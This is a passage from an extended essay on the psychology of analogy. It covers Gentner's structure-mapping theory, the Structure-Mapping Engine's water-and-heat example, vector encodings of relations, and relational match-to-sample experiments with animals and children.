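Recognition may also not always work by likeness. Hampton (2000), in *The Role of Similarity in Natural Categorization*, notes that it seems obvious that it does, since cars are clearly more similar to other cars than to trees. In 1989 the psychologist Lance Rips found a way to separate judgments of similarity from judgments of category. He chose pairs of categories, such as quarters and pizzas, in which one had a nearly fixed size and the other varied, and described an object whose size fell between them. One group judged which category the object was more similar to, and another judged which it was more likely to belong to. On average, people judged a round object about 3.5 inches across to be more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza.

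If people categorised things by how similar they seemed, their judgements of similarity and category should have agreed. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin had already suggested that we choose the category that best explains what we see. They gave the example of a party guest who jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed. We may conclude that he is drunk even if we have never stored a similar case of drunkenness.

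Hofstadter's best reply is that an analogy depends on which differences may slip. The size of a pizza can vary a good deal, but the size of a quarter cannot. Suppose a typical quarter is 1 inch across and quarters vary by a hundredth of an inch, while a typical pizza is 12 inches across and pizzas vary by 3 inches. An object 3.5 inches across is closer in size to the quarter, differing from it by 2.5 inches and from the pizza by 8.5. But it differs from the quarter by 250 times the usual variation, and from the pizza by less than 3 times. A match that took account of variation would therefore favour the pizza.

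This reply is plausible, and we can test it by asking other people how much each category varies before we predict anyone's choice. Otherwise, we could too easily call whichever category people chose the better analogy. But knowing that a mint makes all quarters the same size is knowing something about quarters, not detecting a likeness between a quarter and the object. If categorising depends on such knowledge, it involves more than detecting similarity.

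Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the experiment in 1994 and found that the two judgements differed only when people had to think aloud. This suggests that quick, silent recognition may rely on similarity, while people who have to explain themselves look for a rule. The result supports Hofstadter's view of everyday recognition, but it also suggests that some thinking relies on rules instead.

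### The general and the tumour

In the narrow sense, an analogy pairs things by their roles. In *Analogy and the Roots of Creative Intelligence* (The MIT Press Reader), Keith Holyoak gives the example of a proverb about two dogs that fight over a bone while a third runs away with it. The proverb also fits two companies that weaken each other until a rival overtakes them. Whether most thinking pairs things this way is an empirical question.

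The best-known evidence comes from a problem that the psychologist Karl Duncker devised. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour will also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays will harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, first gave people a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but mines on the roads will explode if a large force passes. The general divides his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive at once. The story matches the tumour problem well but not perfectly. For example, the story mentions the many roads, but the tumour problem does not mention that rays can come from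 many sides.

*Problem-Solving by Analogy* summarises the results of this experiment and a 1983 follow-up. About 10% of people solved the medical problem unaided, and about 30% did so after reading the story. When the researchers also gave a hint to use the story, between 75% and 92% succeeded. According to Davies (2003), an answer in one of the experiments had to include different directions, low intensity and simultaneous arrival to count as a solution, and 76% of those with the standard story gave such an answer.

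The hint did not tell people how the story matched the problem, so most of them could evidently map one onto the other but had failed to notice that the story was relevant. If the groups were comparable, the story with the hint raised the success rate by 65 to 82 percentage points, while the story alone raised it by 20. So only about a quarter to a third of those who could use the analogy did so unprompted. Forgetting does not explain this, because in one experiment people who had memorised the story along with two others could still use it when the researchers told them to. Bauernschmidt replicated the benefit of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

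This is a problem for the idea that thought moves from memory to memory by analogy. Most people did not think of the story, even though they had encountered it only minutes earlier and it contained the solution.

Hofstadter could reply that people had stored a description of soldiers and were now working with a description of a patient. On the 1992 view, neither description had to include the shared idea of splitting up a force and bringing it together at the target, and the match appeared when the hint prompted people to describe both situations again. Two later findings fit this reply. In 1983 the same researchers found that people who had read two such stories, and so had a chance to see what the stories shared, often solved the medical problem without a hint. That benefit may be fragile, since other researchers found none when they presented the problem six minutes later in a different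 setting. Novick and Holyoak (1991) found that expertise in mathematics predicted how well people transferred a solution between mathematical problems, while general skill at analogies did not. We would expect this if noticing an analogy depends on having the right concepts to describe both cases.

The reply explains why distant analogies are hard to notice, but it is also a concession that people often miss them. Hofstadter's better point is that a laboratory puzzle tests a single, unusually distant analogy, which the experimenters chose. When Kevin Dunbar recorded meetings of molecular biologists in the 1990s, he counted between 3 and 15 analogies an hour, mostly with other work in biology. So people do draw relational analogies readily when the cases are close. But 15 an hour is only one every four minutes, whereas Hofstadter's research group believes that analogies occur many times a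 second. Dunbar could count only the analogies that the scientists spoke aloud, and nobody has shown that unspoken ones make up the difference. Analogy in the narrow sense is therefore a real and sometimes powerful part of thinking, but the evidence does not show that it makes up nearly all of it.

Hofstadter's thesis that nearly all thinking is analogy does not show, in either sense of "analogy", that most cognition does not represent the world. The broad sense makes the thesis nearly true, but it covers the newspaper reader who thinks of ethnic cleansing, and it is hard to believe the reader is only detecting something. The narrow sense excludes the photo program, which is the best example of an analogy that needs no representation of how things are related.

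## The view that analogy requires represented relations

A measure of overall likeness is enough for the photo program, which only has to find the closest stored picture, but the psychologist Dedre Gentner argued that it is not enough for analogy. Someone who hears that a battery is like a reservoir takes it to mean that both store energy and release it to power something. As Gentner points out in *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the analogy would be no stronger if both tended to be cylindrical, and their difference in size does not weaken it. Likewise, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

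### Relations before features

Gentner's theory distinguishes attributes, which are true of one thing, from relations, which hold between two or more. "The sun is yellow" describes an attribute, and "the planet revolves around the sun" describes a relation. An analogy applies relations from a familiar situation, the base, to another, the target, but omits most attributes. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system should conclude that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow.

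Two rules constrain the pairing. Each item pairs with at most one other, and if two relations match, the items that play the same role in them must match too. Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate this with "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." Fido pairs with Fluffy because both do the chasing, and Fluffy pairs with Squeaky because both are chased. Fluffy in the first sentence cannot also pair with Fluffy in the second, even though they are the two most similar items in the example.

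These rules do not determine which relations to carry over. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but only "more massive" belongs in the analogy with the atom. Gentner attributes this to mass being part of a connected system. If the planet were more massive, the sun would revolve around it, but the orbit does not depend on which is hotter. She calls the preference for connected systems systematicity. The relations in such a system are connected by other relations, such as causing.

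In one of Gentner's studies, people wrote interpretations of comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb". Judges who did not know the theory then sorted the content of each statement into attributes and relations. The interpretations contained more relations than attributes, but the same people's descriptions of the objects did not. In *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, Gentner and Markman (1997) extended the theory to ordinary judgements of similarity, which they think also involve lining up the parts of two mental representations. If they are right, noticing that two things are alike often takes more than measuring the distance between their representations.

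### Water flow and heat flow

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989) turned the theory into a program in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*. In their main example, water runs from a beaker through a pipe into a vial, and heat passes from hot coffee along a metal bar into an ice cube. The table shows the program's entire input. FLOW lists where the flow starts, where it ends, what flows and what it flows through.

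| Water flow (base) | Heat flow (target) |
|---|---|
| GREATER(pressure of beaker, pressure of vial) | GREATER(temperature of coffee, temperature of ice cube) |
| FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe) | FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar) |
| CAUSE(the pressure difference, the flow) | |
| GREATER(diameter of beaker, diameter of vial) | |
| LIQUID(water) | LIQUID(coffee) |
| FLAT-TOP(water) | FLAT-TOP(coffee) |

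The program receives the two columns separately, without the row alignment. It first pairs any two statements that use the same relation or attribute, so the temperature difference pairs with both the pressure difference and the diameter difference. Each pairing requires others. If the pressure difference matches the temperature difference, the beaker's pressure must match the coffee's temperature, and the beaker must match the coffee. Relations must have the same name to pair, but quantities such as pressure and temperature can pair under different names. This stage produces 14 local matches, some of which conflict. For instance, the coffee pairs with the beaker as the source of a flow and with the water as a liquid.

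Next, the program merges the local matches into the largest sets that respect the two rules. There are three:

1. The pressure difference matches the temperature difference, and the flow of water matches the flow of heat. The beaker pairs with the coffee, the vial with the ice cube, the water with the heat and the pipe with the bar.
2. The difference in diameter matches the temperature difference. The beaker pairs with the coffee and the vial with the ice cube.
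3. The water pairs with the coffee, because both are liquids with flat tops.

The rules allow the match between the flows to join the second set, since the same objects correspond. It joins the pressure difference instead because CAUSE connects that difference to the flow in the water description.

The program then looks for statements about water that are connected to a set of matches but have no counterpart in the target. The first set has one, which is that the pressure difference causes the flow. When the program replaces each item with its partner, the result is:

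CAUSE(GREATER(temperature of coffee, temperature of ice cube), FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar)).

In words, the difference in temperature causes the heat to flow. Neither the heat description nor any of the 14 matches contained this statement.

Finally, the program scores each set by adding up the scores of its local matches. Each local match starts with some score and passes 80% of its total down to each match among its parts. If a match between two "greater" statements scored 0.65, it would add 0.52 to the match between each pair of quantities beneath it. Matches in a deep structure therefore score higher, because they receive more from the matches above them. The first set scores highest and the match between the two liquids scores lowest. This run used rules that allow attributes to count. Under the program's stricter rules for analogy, the water and the coffee would not have matched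 as liquids.

The program does not check whether its inferences are true. If the water description also included the fact that the flow makes the beaker lighter, the program would infer that the heat flow makes the coffee lighter. In fact, any change in weight from the heat flow would be too small for a kitchen scale to detect. Falkenhainer and colleagues call these inferences surmises and leave other programs to test them.

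### What the theory shows about representation

The program is modelling, by the definition used for the street map, because it combines statements to work out something not currently given. It can do this only because the statements record which thing plays which part. If people draw analogies this way, they must already represent who does what to whom before they can draw one. Analogy then could not replace representation, and the claim that drawing an analogy is only detecting a similarity would be false.

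Some of the best evidence that people represent relations when they draw analogies comes from cases where likeness and role conflict. *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, 1998) describes two pictures, one of a robot making a repair and one of a man repairing a robot. People can pair the two robots because they look alike, or pair the first robot with the man because both are doing the repairing, but they do not mix the two schemes. Pairing the robot with the man is hard to explain unless people register who is repairing whom.

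Some analogies may not need a represented relation. In 1973 David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson treated analogy as a step through a space where similar things lie close together. Suppose we place animals by size and fierceness, with the horse at (9, 2), the donkey at (6, 2) and the wolf at (5, 8). The step from horse to donkey is three units down in size. The same step from the wolf leads to (2, 8), where the nearest animal might be the fox. People's answers to such puzzles fitted this account. The relation between horse and donkey is just the difference between their positions, and no state in the system stands for it.

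Gentner accepts that such spaces deal well with attributes but thinks they are extremely limited in expressing relations. She seems right about chasing. We can tell from two animals' positions in a space of animals which is larger, but we can't tell from Fido's and Fluffy's positions which chased the other. So her conclusion holds for analogies that depend on facts like who chased whom, but not for every puzzle of the form "horse is to donkey as wolf is to what?"

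The theory also leaves open what the program's statements are about. Hofstadter objected that the program has "no knowledge of any of the concepts involved in the two situations". If we replaced "flow" with "glurp" in both columns, it would produce the same mapping. Forbus and his co-authors reply that some of their descriptions come from physics programs in which the terms are richly connected, but concede that neither their program nor Copycat has any true external reference. The theory therefore explains what form a description must have to support an analogy, but not what makes the description represent heat rather than something else with the same structure. To explain that, a defender still needs one of the theories of content discussed earlier, such as those based on function or exploitation.

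### Dog bites man

The simplest way to turn a sentence into a vector is to count its words. If the vector has one place each for "dog", "bites" and "man", then "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" both become (1, 1, 1), so no comparison of their vectors can tell the sentences apart. A common measure is the dot product, which multiplies the entries in each place and adds up the results. It gives 3 for the two sentences, the same as for either sentence compared with itself.

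We can avoid this by giving each combination of animal and role its own place in the vector. The four places stand for dog as biter, man as biter, dog as bitten and man as bitten. "Dog bites man" is then (1, 0, 0, 1) and "man bites dog" is (0, 1, 1, 0), with a dot product of 0. But this encoding does not help with analogy. "Cat bites woman" would need four more places, and its vector would share no non-zero places with the one for "dog bites man", although the same thing happens in both.

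Analogy needs an encoding from which a system can recover a role and its occupant separately. Holographic reduced representations, for example, use one vector for "biter" and another for "dog", combine the two by a fixed operation into a third of the same length, and add the result to a similar combination for "bitten" and "man". By approximately reversing the operation, a system can recover the occupant of the biter role. If it does this for both sentences, it can pair the dog with the cat. Another scheme uses timing to link roles to occupants, so that the units for "dog" and "biter" are active together at one moment and those for "man" and "bitten" at another.

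These encodings consist only of numbers or patterns of activity, but they preserve who did what to whom. Gentner's argument therefore counts only against vectors that lose the roles. A network that processes words in order will usually also produce different vectors for the two sentences, but that difference alone does not show that the network has represented the relation.

In *Representation and Computation in Cognitive Models*, Forbus, Liang and Rabkina (2017) doubted that vectors were adequate for analogy in practice. They said that a program which drew analogies with holographic representations produced no inferences, so it could match heat to water but could not infer that a temperature difference drives the flow of heat. They also thought vectors would not scale. The part of the Cyc knowledge base they used had more than 118,000 attributes and about 28,000 relations between two or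 three things, and vector methods had handled at most a tenth as many relations. They added that neural networks need too many examples to learn. Seven-month-old infants picked up a grammar-like pattern from 16 examples, each heard three times, and a model based on structure-mapping learned from the same number, but networks needed orders of magnitude more.

This position was reasonable in 2017, before large language models. The prediction about scale has not held up, since language models compute with vectors throughout and now handle sentences about almost any relation a person can name. The point about learning has held up better, because these models still train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Gentner and Forbus now say it is an open question whether generative AI can draw analogies without help from a symbol system.

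### Who writes the descriptions

Hofstadter's group complained that the designers of this program, like those of BACON, had done the hard part themselves by supplying ready-made descriptions. Hofstadter said a similar program shrank each real situation to "a tiny, frozen caricature of itself".

The heat example includes distractions, such as the diameters and the flat tops, so it is not quite a caricature. But another example, from Forbus and his co-authors, shows how much depends on the description. If one description says that Fred is louder than Gina and another that Bruno is bigger than Peewee, the program finds no match, because "louder" and "bigger" are different relations. If they say instead that Fred's loudness is greater than Gina's and that Bruno's size is greater than Peewee's, the program matches them immediately. Whoever chose the second wording had already identified much of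 what the two cases have in common.

They answer that a mind can do this rewording too, and that children may learn to do it. Four-year-olds were at chance when deciding whether black-grey-black goes better with big-little-big or big-big-little. The children could see the match after intensive practice within each dimension, or after learning words for patterns such as symmetry.

In reply to the larger charge, they say that calling analogy a kind of perception is "too vague to be useful" as a technical proposal. They accept that comparing two things can change how we describe them. In one experiment, participants saw a figure whose hand could have three or four prongs. Participants said it had three when comparing it with a three-pronged figure, and four when comparing it with a four-pronged one. But they deny that describing and comparing must therefore be a single process. The heart and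 lungs also depend on each other, and biologists have learned a great deal by studying them separately.

Phineas, a program that Falkenhainer built around the engine, shows how the two processes could alternate. It started with a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick is put in cold water, but had no theory of heat. It found a stored case in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal, and used the engine to propose a similar process for temperature. The proposal didn't specify what the heat flows through. Phineas inferred that contact could serve as the path, because liquids flow along connections and the brick touches the water. It then ran a simulation to check whether the new theory explained the temperatures.

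Forbus and his co-authors also argue that Copycat is itself hand-tailored, because its designers fixed in advance which concepts could slip into which. They imagine a puzzle in which *abc* changes to *abd*, and the solver must change "Mercury, Venus, Earth" in the same way. The engine could arrive at "Mercury, Venus, Mars" if it had the order of the letters and the order of the planets from the sun. Copycat could do so only if someone had already linked the two orders. They object to Hofstadter's view that casual discussion with a few friends could show whether a program's answers seemed natural, because testing models this way makes it hard for researchers to find out when they are wrong.

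Phineas is a counterexample to the claim that a separate mapping program can never help to build descriptions. It does not fully answer the complaint about ready-made descriptions, because its programmers supplied 174 relational terms and 64 rules of physics. Copycat had only 26 such terms, but people chose the vocabulary for both programs. The complaint is somewhat weaker now because, according to Gentner and Forbus, other programs have computed most of the engine's inputs over the past two decades. One of them, CogSketch, computes relations such as "above" and "inside" from drawings. It then uses the engine to solve Raven's matrices, a standard intelligence test in which the solver completes a pattern of shapes, and scores in the 61st percentile. Its designers still decided which relations it computes, so the origin of the relations remains unexplained.

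### How a memory comes to mind

The engine compares two cases it is given, but a person drawing an analogy usually has to recall the earlier case first. Aligning a new problem with everything in memory would take too long. Gentner and Forbus describe a two-stage model called MAC/FAC, short for "many are called but few are chosen". The first stage represents every case in memory as a vector and uses a fast, crude comparison to pick out a few candidates. In the second stage, the engine compares the structure of each candidate with that of the new case.

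One way to make such vectors is to count how often each term occurs in a description. Suppose the new case is the heat description above, and memory contains the water description and a description of a glass of iced coffee in a warmer room.

| Term | Heat flow (new) | Water flow | Iced coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Greater | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Flow | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Liquid | 1 | 1 | 1 |
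| Flat top | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pressure | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Diameter | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Cause | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Dot product with the new case** | | **5** | **7** |

The crude comparison ranks the iced coffee memory above the water memory, but the second stage reverses that order if both memories reach it. Coffee is the warmer thing in the new case and the cooler thing in the iced coffee memory, so the engine cannot match coffee with coffee and also match the two temperature differences. The water memory has no such conflict, and only that memory includes a cause. If only one memory could go through, the engine would never receive the useful water memory.

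This would explain why so few people who had read about the general and the fortress thought of it when given the tumour problem. Descriptions of armies and of rays share few terms, so the first stage probably filters the story out. The hint to use the story bypasses that stage. Forbus and his co-authors conclude that retrieval is "a stupider, more surface driven" process than mapping. They do not consider this a bad design, since things that look alike often behave alike.

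Critics, including Hofstadter and Sander, objected that memorising stories in a laboratory is unlike ordinary life. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reports a study by Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino that addressed this objection by using popular films the participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants had to argue a case by comparing it with something else. 70% used the film when the case resembled it both on the surface and in its relations, and 30% did when only the relations matched. Surface likeness evidently matters a great deal outside laboratory memory tasks, but people sometimes retrieve a case by its relations alone.

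In the two-stage model, similarity detection contributes to thinking by selecting what the mind compares, but detection alone is not enough. The similarity score cannot distinguish a dog that bites a man from a man who bites a dog, and only the second stage produces inferences. In MAC/FAC, even the crude vectors come from descriptions that already contain relations, so the model does not show that a mind could begin with vectors and acquire relations later.

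## Whether matching same with same shows that a relation is represented

Gentner's program can draw an analogy because a person or another program has already described both cases in terms of relations. Researchers can't read how a pigeon or a three-year-old represents the cases, so they have to infer it from choices. Many of their experiments test sameness, which is about the simplest relation there is.

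In a **same-different task**, an animal sees two or more pictures and learns to give one response if they are all alike and another if they differ. The psychologist David Premack designed **relational match-to-sample** to find out whether apes and monkeys could draw analogies. In this task, the animal sees a sample pair of pictures and chooses between two other pairs. If each letter stands for a picture, the right choice for the sample AA is BB, not CD, and the right choice for the sample EF is GH, not JJ. The right pair never contains a picture from the sample, so the animal can't succeed by looking for something it has just seen.

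Simple matching is much easier than relational matching. Honeybees and ten-month-old infants can learn to choose A over B after seeing A. Kroupin and Carey (2022), in *The Importance of Inference in Relational Reasoning*, point out that this requires no idea of sameness, because the animal can hold the sample in memory and pick whatever fits it. In relational matching, neither choice fits the sample in that way. The animal apparently has to register that the two pictures in the sample are the same, then look for another pair in which the pictures are the same.

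### Measuring variety instead

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, deny that either task requires an animal to represent a relation. The animal could gauge how varied each display is, much as it might gauge brightness, and choose the display whose variety is closest to the sample's. This would give the right answers, because AA and BB are uniform while EF and GH are varied. But the gauge would be only a detector. It yields one amount for the whole display and doesn't record which picture differs from which, so nothing in the animal would stand for a relation between two pictures.

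Researchers usually measure variety by entropy, a quantity from information theory. If *p* is the share of a display's icons that are of one kind, the entropy in bits is the sum, over all the kinds present, of

*p* × log₂(1/*p*).

With sixteen different icons, each kind has a share of 1/16, and log₂ 16 is 4, so the entropy is 16 × 1/16 × 4 = 4 bits. With two different icons, it is 2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1 bit. With identical icons, there is one kind with a share of 1, and log₂ 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0 however many icons there are. For these displays, entropy is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify an icon picked at random, so a display of sixteen different icons takes four questions.

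Suppose an animal has learned to match displays of sixteen icons, all alike or all different, and the experimenter cuts the sample to two icons. Two identical icons still have an entropy of 0, so an animal that matches displays by their entropy should do as well with them as before. Two different icons have an entropy of 1, which is closer to 0 than to the 4 of sixteen different icons, so this animal should tend to match them with the "same" display. An animal that represents sameness and difference as relations should still match them with the "different" display, since the two icons are as different from each other as any two of the sixteen.

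### Two icons instead of sixteen

Pigeons behave as the entropy account predicts. *Concept Learning in Animals* (Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues, 2008) describes a same-different experiment in which birds trained on displays of sixteen icons averaged 89% correct. Their accuracy fell to 73% with eight icons, 54% with four and 49% with two. The extra errors came from displays of different icons, which the birds increasingly classed as "same".

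Fagot, Wasserman and Young (*Discriminating the relation between relations*, 2001) trained two baboons and two people on relational matching with displays of sixteen icons. Both baboons learned the task and could do it with new icons. Penn and colleagues report that when the samples shrank to two icons, the baboons fell to chance on "different" trials but did as well as before on "same" trials, while the people were hardly affected. Zentall and colleagues describe the baboons' errors as a strong tendency to choose "same". On either description, the errors are lopsided, which is hard to explain if small displays merely confused the baboons.

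Two baboons and two people are a very small sample from which to infer a difference between species. Another experiment gives the baboon result some support. In *Same-different conceptualization by baboons (Papio papio)*, Wasserman, Fagot and Young (2001) trained six baboons on the same-different task. The baboons' responses to displays that combined identical and different icons varied with how mixed the display was.

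People's responses vary more than the comparison suggests. When Michael Young and Edward Wasserman gave college students the same-different task, about 80% treated any display with an odd icon as "different". The other 20% gave graded responses, as pigeons and baboons do, choosing "same" more often as the number of different icons fell. A sample of two people could therefore easily have included one who responded as baboons do. The students who gave graded responses presumably knew what "same" means, so such responses are poor evidence that a subject lacks the concept.

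### The same test on children

In *Children's representation of abstract relations in relational/array match-to-sample tasks*, Hochmann, Tuerk and colleagues (2017) ran the comparison on many more subjects. They tested 98 adults on relational matching with sixteen icons, and 99% chose correctly on the first trial, before any feedback. Most explained their choices by saying that the icons were the same or different.

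Young children did worse. In groups of 24, three-year-olds averaged 66% correct with sixteen icons and four-year-olds 86%. With two icons, four-year-olds got 54%, no better than guessing. In another experiment, children aged three to five showed a milder form of the baboons' pattern. When they moved from practising on sixteen icons to two, their accuracy on "different" trials dropped from 83% to 61%, while the drop on "same" trials, from 77% to 68%, was not statistically significant.

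Displays of sixteen icons differ from displays of two in number as well as variety, so the smaller displays might simply be harder to read. To test this, the researchers made displays of sixteen icons in which thirteen were identical and three were unique. The thirteen contribute 13/16 × log₂(16/13), or about 0.24 bits, to the entropy, and the three contribute 3 × 1/16 × 4, or 0.75 bits. The total is about 1 bit, the same as for two different icons. Three-year-olds could not match these displays and uniform ones correctly, scoring 52%, although other three-year-olds had succeeded with sixteen icons when the entropies were 0 and 4 bits. The small difference in variety therefore caused at least part of the difficulty.

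Four-year-olds averaged 65% on this test, but the average is misleading because seven of them got every trial right and the other seventeen were at chance as a group. Most of the explanations the seven gave mentioned sameness or difference. The five-year-olds who took the two-icon task split in the same way, with seven of 24 scoring perfectly. The children with perfect scores had evidently found the relation.

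So three-year-olds can pass the sixteen-icon task without using the relation that adults use. Hochmann and colleagues claim only that the children used some continuous quantity that at least correlates with entropy, because they did not run all the controls used in animal studies.

### Baboons that answered by category

Flemming, Thompson and Fagot (2013), in *Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations*, tested whether subjects match displays by how much variety they contain or by whether all the shapes are alike. They trained eight baboons and eight people to match rows of four shapes that were either all alike (AAAA, with an entropy of 0) or all different (ABCD, with an entropy of 2). They then added mixed samples such as AAAB, whose entropy of 0.81 is nearer to that of "all the same". A subject that matched by amount of variety should choose the "same"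 display, but one that judged whether the shapes were all alike should choose "different". The researchers rewarded most of these trials whichever display the subject chose, so that the rewards could not teach an answer.

Both species chose "different" more often than chance for every mixed sample, and the baboons' pattern of choices was almost identical to the people's. Flemming and his co-authors concluded that baboons, like people, had represented the relations as categories.

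The result rules out a simple rule of choosing the nearest amount of variety, but variety could still explain the choices in at least two ways. Zentall and colleagues had already suggested that all species might judge variety and differ only in their threshold for "different". A baboon that treats anything above, say, 0.5 bits as "different" would pass this test.

The other possibility is that baboons do not perceive equal steps in entropy as equal. People and animals usually notice a given change more easily when the starting amount is small. Hochmann and colleagues found that a curve based on log(entropy + 1), which stretches the low end of the scale, fitted the choices of the less successful children slightly better than a straight line did. The table applies that curve to baboons and gives each sample's position on a scale from 0% ("all the same") to 100% ("all different").

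| Sample | Entropy | Position on the plain scale | Position on the stretched scale | What baboons chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAB | 0.81 | 41% | 54% | "Different" |
| AABB | 1.00 | 50% | 63% | "Different" |
| AABC | 1.50 | 75% | 83% | "Different" |
| AB, after training on sixteen icons | 1.00 | 25% | 43% | Chance, or "same" |

On the stretched scale, all three mixed samples are nearer to "all different", so matching by amount of variety predicts what the baboons did. The scale also puts two different icons not far from the middle for the baboons trained on sixteen icons, which fits a fall to chance. The curve comes from children, so this calculation does not show that the baboons used variety. But because of it, AAAB is not clearly a case where matching by variety predicts the opposite of what they chose.

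Neither explanation fits all the results. Both species were at chance when the odd shape was at one end of the row, as in AAAB or BAAA, but they chose "different" when it was in the middle. Moving the odd shape changes neither the entropy of the row nor whether all the shapes are alike.

The eight baboons were also unusual in having already learned to match pairs of shapes, which most baboons fail to do. In Fagot and Thompson's *Generalized Relational Matching by Guinea Baboons (Papio papio) in Two-by-Two-Item Analogy Problems* (2011), only six of 29 learned the task, and Kroupin and Carey put the training at 17,000 to 30,000 trials. Five of the six could then match pairs of new shapes, even when the wrong pair shared a shape with the sample, as when AA has to go with BB and not with AC, so they were clearly not relying on the likeness of individual shapes. But Hochmann and colleagues suggest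 that so much training might have taught them to tell an entropy of 0 from an entropy of 1.

### Crows, and blocks glued together

Two crows needed far less training. In *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015) first taught them to match cards by colour, shape and number of items, then showed them cards with pairs of shapes. On three-quarters of the trials, the right card repeated the sample's sizes, shapes or colours, and the crows found mealworms only if they chose it. On the rest, the right card matched the sample only in the relation between its two shapes, and the crows found mealworms whichever card they chose. In the first sessions, they chose the right card on about 78% of these relational trials, slightly more often than on the others.

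The speed is impressive and hard to attribute to thousands of rewarded guesses. But the cards did not separate the relation from variety, measured as entropy. Every pair of matching items had an entropy of 0 and every pair of differing items an entropy of 1, in both the sample and the choices, so a crow that could tell these amounts apart would have passed. Smirnova and colleagues say it would be premature to suppose that crows process the relations as people do.

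Walker and Gopnik (2017), in *More than meets the eye*, held the appearance of a display constant. They showed toddlers aged 18 to 30 months a box that played music when two identical blocks were on it, but not when two different blocks were. The toddlers then chose between a new identical pair and a new different pair. For half of the 80 children, the researchers had glued each pair into a single object. The glued and separate blocks had the same colours, shapes and symmetry, but only the separate ones were two things that could be the same as each other.

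With separate blocks, 73% of the toddlers chose the identical pair, but with glued blocks only 40% chose the corresponding object, which was not reliably different from chance. If they had been responding to how varied the coloured surfaces looked, the glue should not have mattered.

This is good evidence against a gauge that measures variety across the whole visible surface, but weaker evidence against one that measures variety among separate objects, because the glued objects were no longer separate. The task was also easier than full relational matching, because only identical pairs made music and a child needed just one rule, "choose the two that are the same". That may be why toddlers passed it while older children failed Hochmann's two-icon task.

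Baboons have shown nearly the opposite pattern. In Fagot and Parron's *Relational Matching in Baboons (Papio papio) With Reduced Grouping Requirements* (2010), six baboons learned to match figures made of two touching patches of colour, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers put a gap between the patches. They may have learned what a one-coloured or two-coloured figure looks like, which doesn't require comparing two things. However, some baboons later learned to match separate shapes.

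### Failing a task one could pass

A subject may fail a matching test even though it can represent the relation, just as another may pass by using a shortcut. Nearly all four-year-olds understand the words "same" and "different", according to Hochmann and colleagues, yet most of them failed to match pairs of icons. The children who failed could probably still represent the relation, at least to some degree.

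Kroupin and Carey distinguish four reasons a subject may fail to match same with same. It may be unable to form an abstract idea of sameness, or it may form the idea but be unable to hold everything in mind. It may be able to form the idea but lack the experience needed. Or it may already have the idea and not expect it to matter. For example, someone who knows that "run" and "destroy" are both verbs may still match words by length.

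They also studied adults, who certainly have the idea of sameness, to show that expectations alone can make a difference. On the standard task, 601 adults chose the relational match 96% of the time without feedback, which left little room for improvement, so the researchers used a modified version on which adults made relational matches only about half the time. Eight trials of simple matching by number or size beforehand raised the rate of relational matches, but eight trials of matching by colour or overall identity did not. The practice could not have given adults the idea of sameness, so it must have changed what they looked for. It may have discouraged them from matching by colour and shape, which are usually the most obvious features.

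The two crows had been trained with number and size before they saw any pairs. That training may have helped them in the same way, although they could also have learned from the rewarded trials mixed in with the test. The experiment with adults shows that expectations can cause failure, but not that they do so in any particular species.

Still, it weakens Penn and colleagues' claim in *Darwin's mistake* that there is "compelling evidence of an absence" of higher-order relational thought in other animals. That claim goes further than saying that success on these tasks is inconclusive. In a 2013 study by Leyre Castro and Wasserman, 52% of college students failed to learn a same-different task with two items in 48 trials with feedback. We would not conclude that these students cannot represent difference. Some of them had apparently been testing much more elaborate rules about the pictures.

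The results of training with symbols can be explained in more than one way for the same reason. In 1997 Roger Thompson and colleagues tested chimpanzees that had learned to choose a heart shape for two identical objects and a diagonal shape for two different ones. The chimpanzees matched relations correctly on at least 80% of trials, even though every choice earned a reward. Young chimpanzees without such training had failed. A symbol could turn the task into simple matching, since an animal that thinks "heart" when it sees AA only has to find another pair that makes it think "heart". But the training might instead have created an idea of sameness, drawn attention to one the chimpanzees already had, or taught them to associate the heart with low variety.

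A task with no correct answer can measure expectations more directly. *Relational Reasoning Across Cultures*, a 2026 study, uses such a task to compare children in South Korea, the United States and China. In its ambiguous version, the children hear music that they could attribute either to one particular block, such as a blue square, or to a difference between two blocks. They then choose either a pair of blue squares or a yellow circle paired with a red triangle. A child who picks the squares may be able to represent difference but think that the blue square causes the music.

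### Cases that separate the explanations

Premack's best-known chimpanzee, Sarah, once seemed able to do much more than match pairs. In 1981 Douglas Gillan and colleagues reported that she could complete analogies between shapes. For example, if a large blue triangle went with a small blue triangle, a large yellow crescent should go with a small yellow crescent. Twenty years later, David Oden and colleagues tested her with figures that could change in size, colour, shape or filling. To a person, a change of colour and shape is different from a change of size and filling. Sarah treated them as equivalent because she counted two changes in each and did not register what kind they were.

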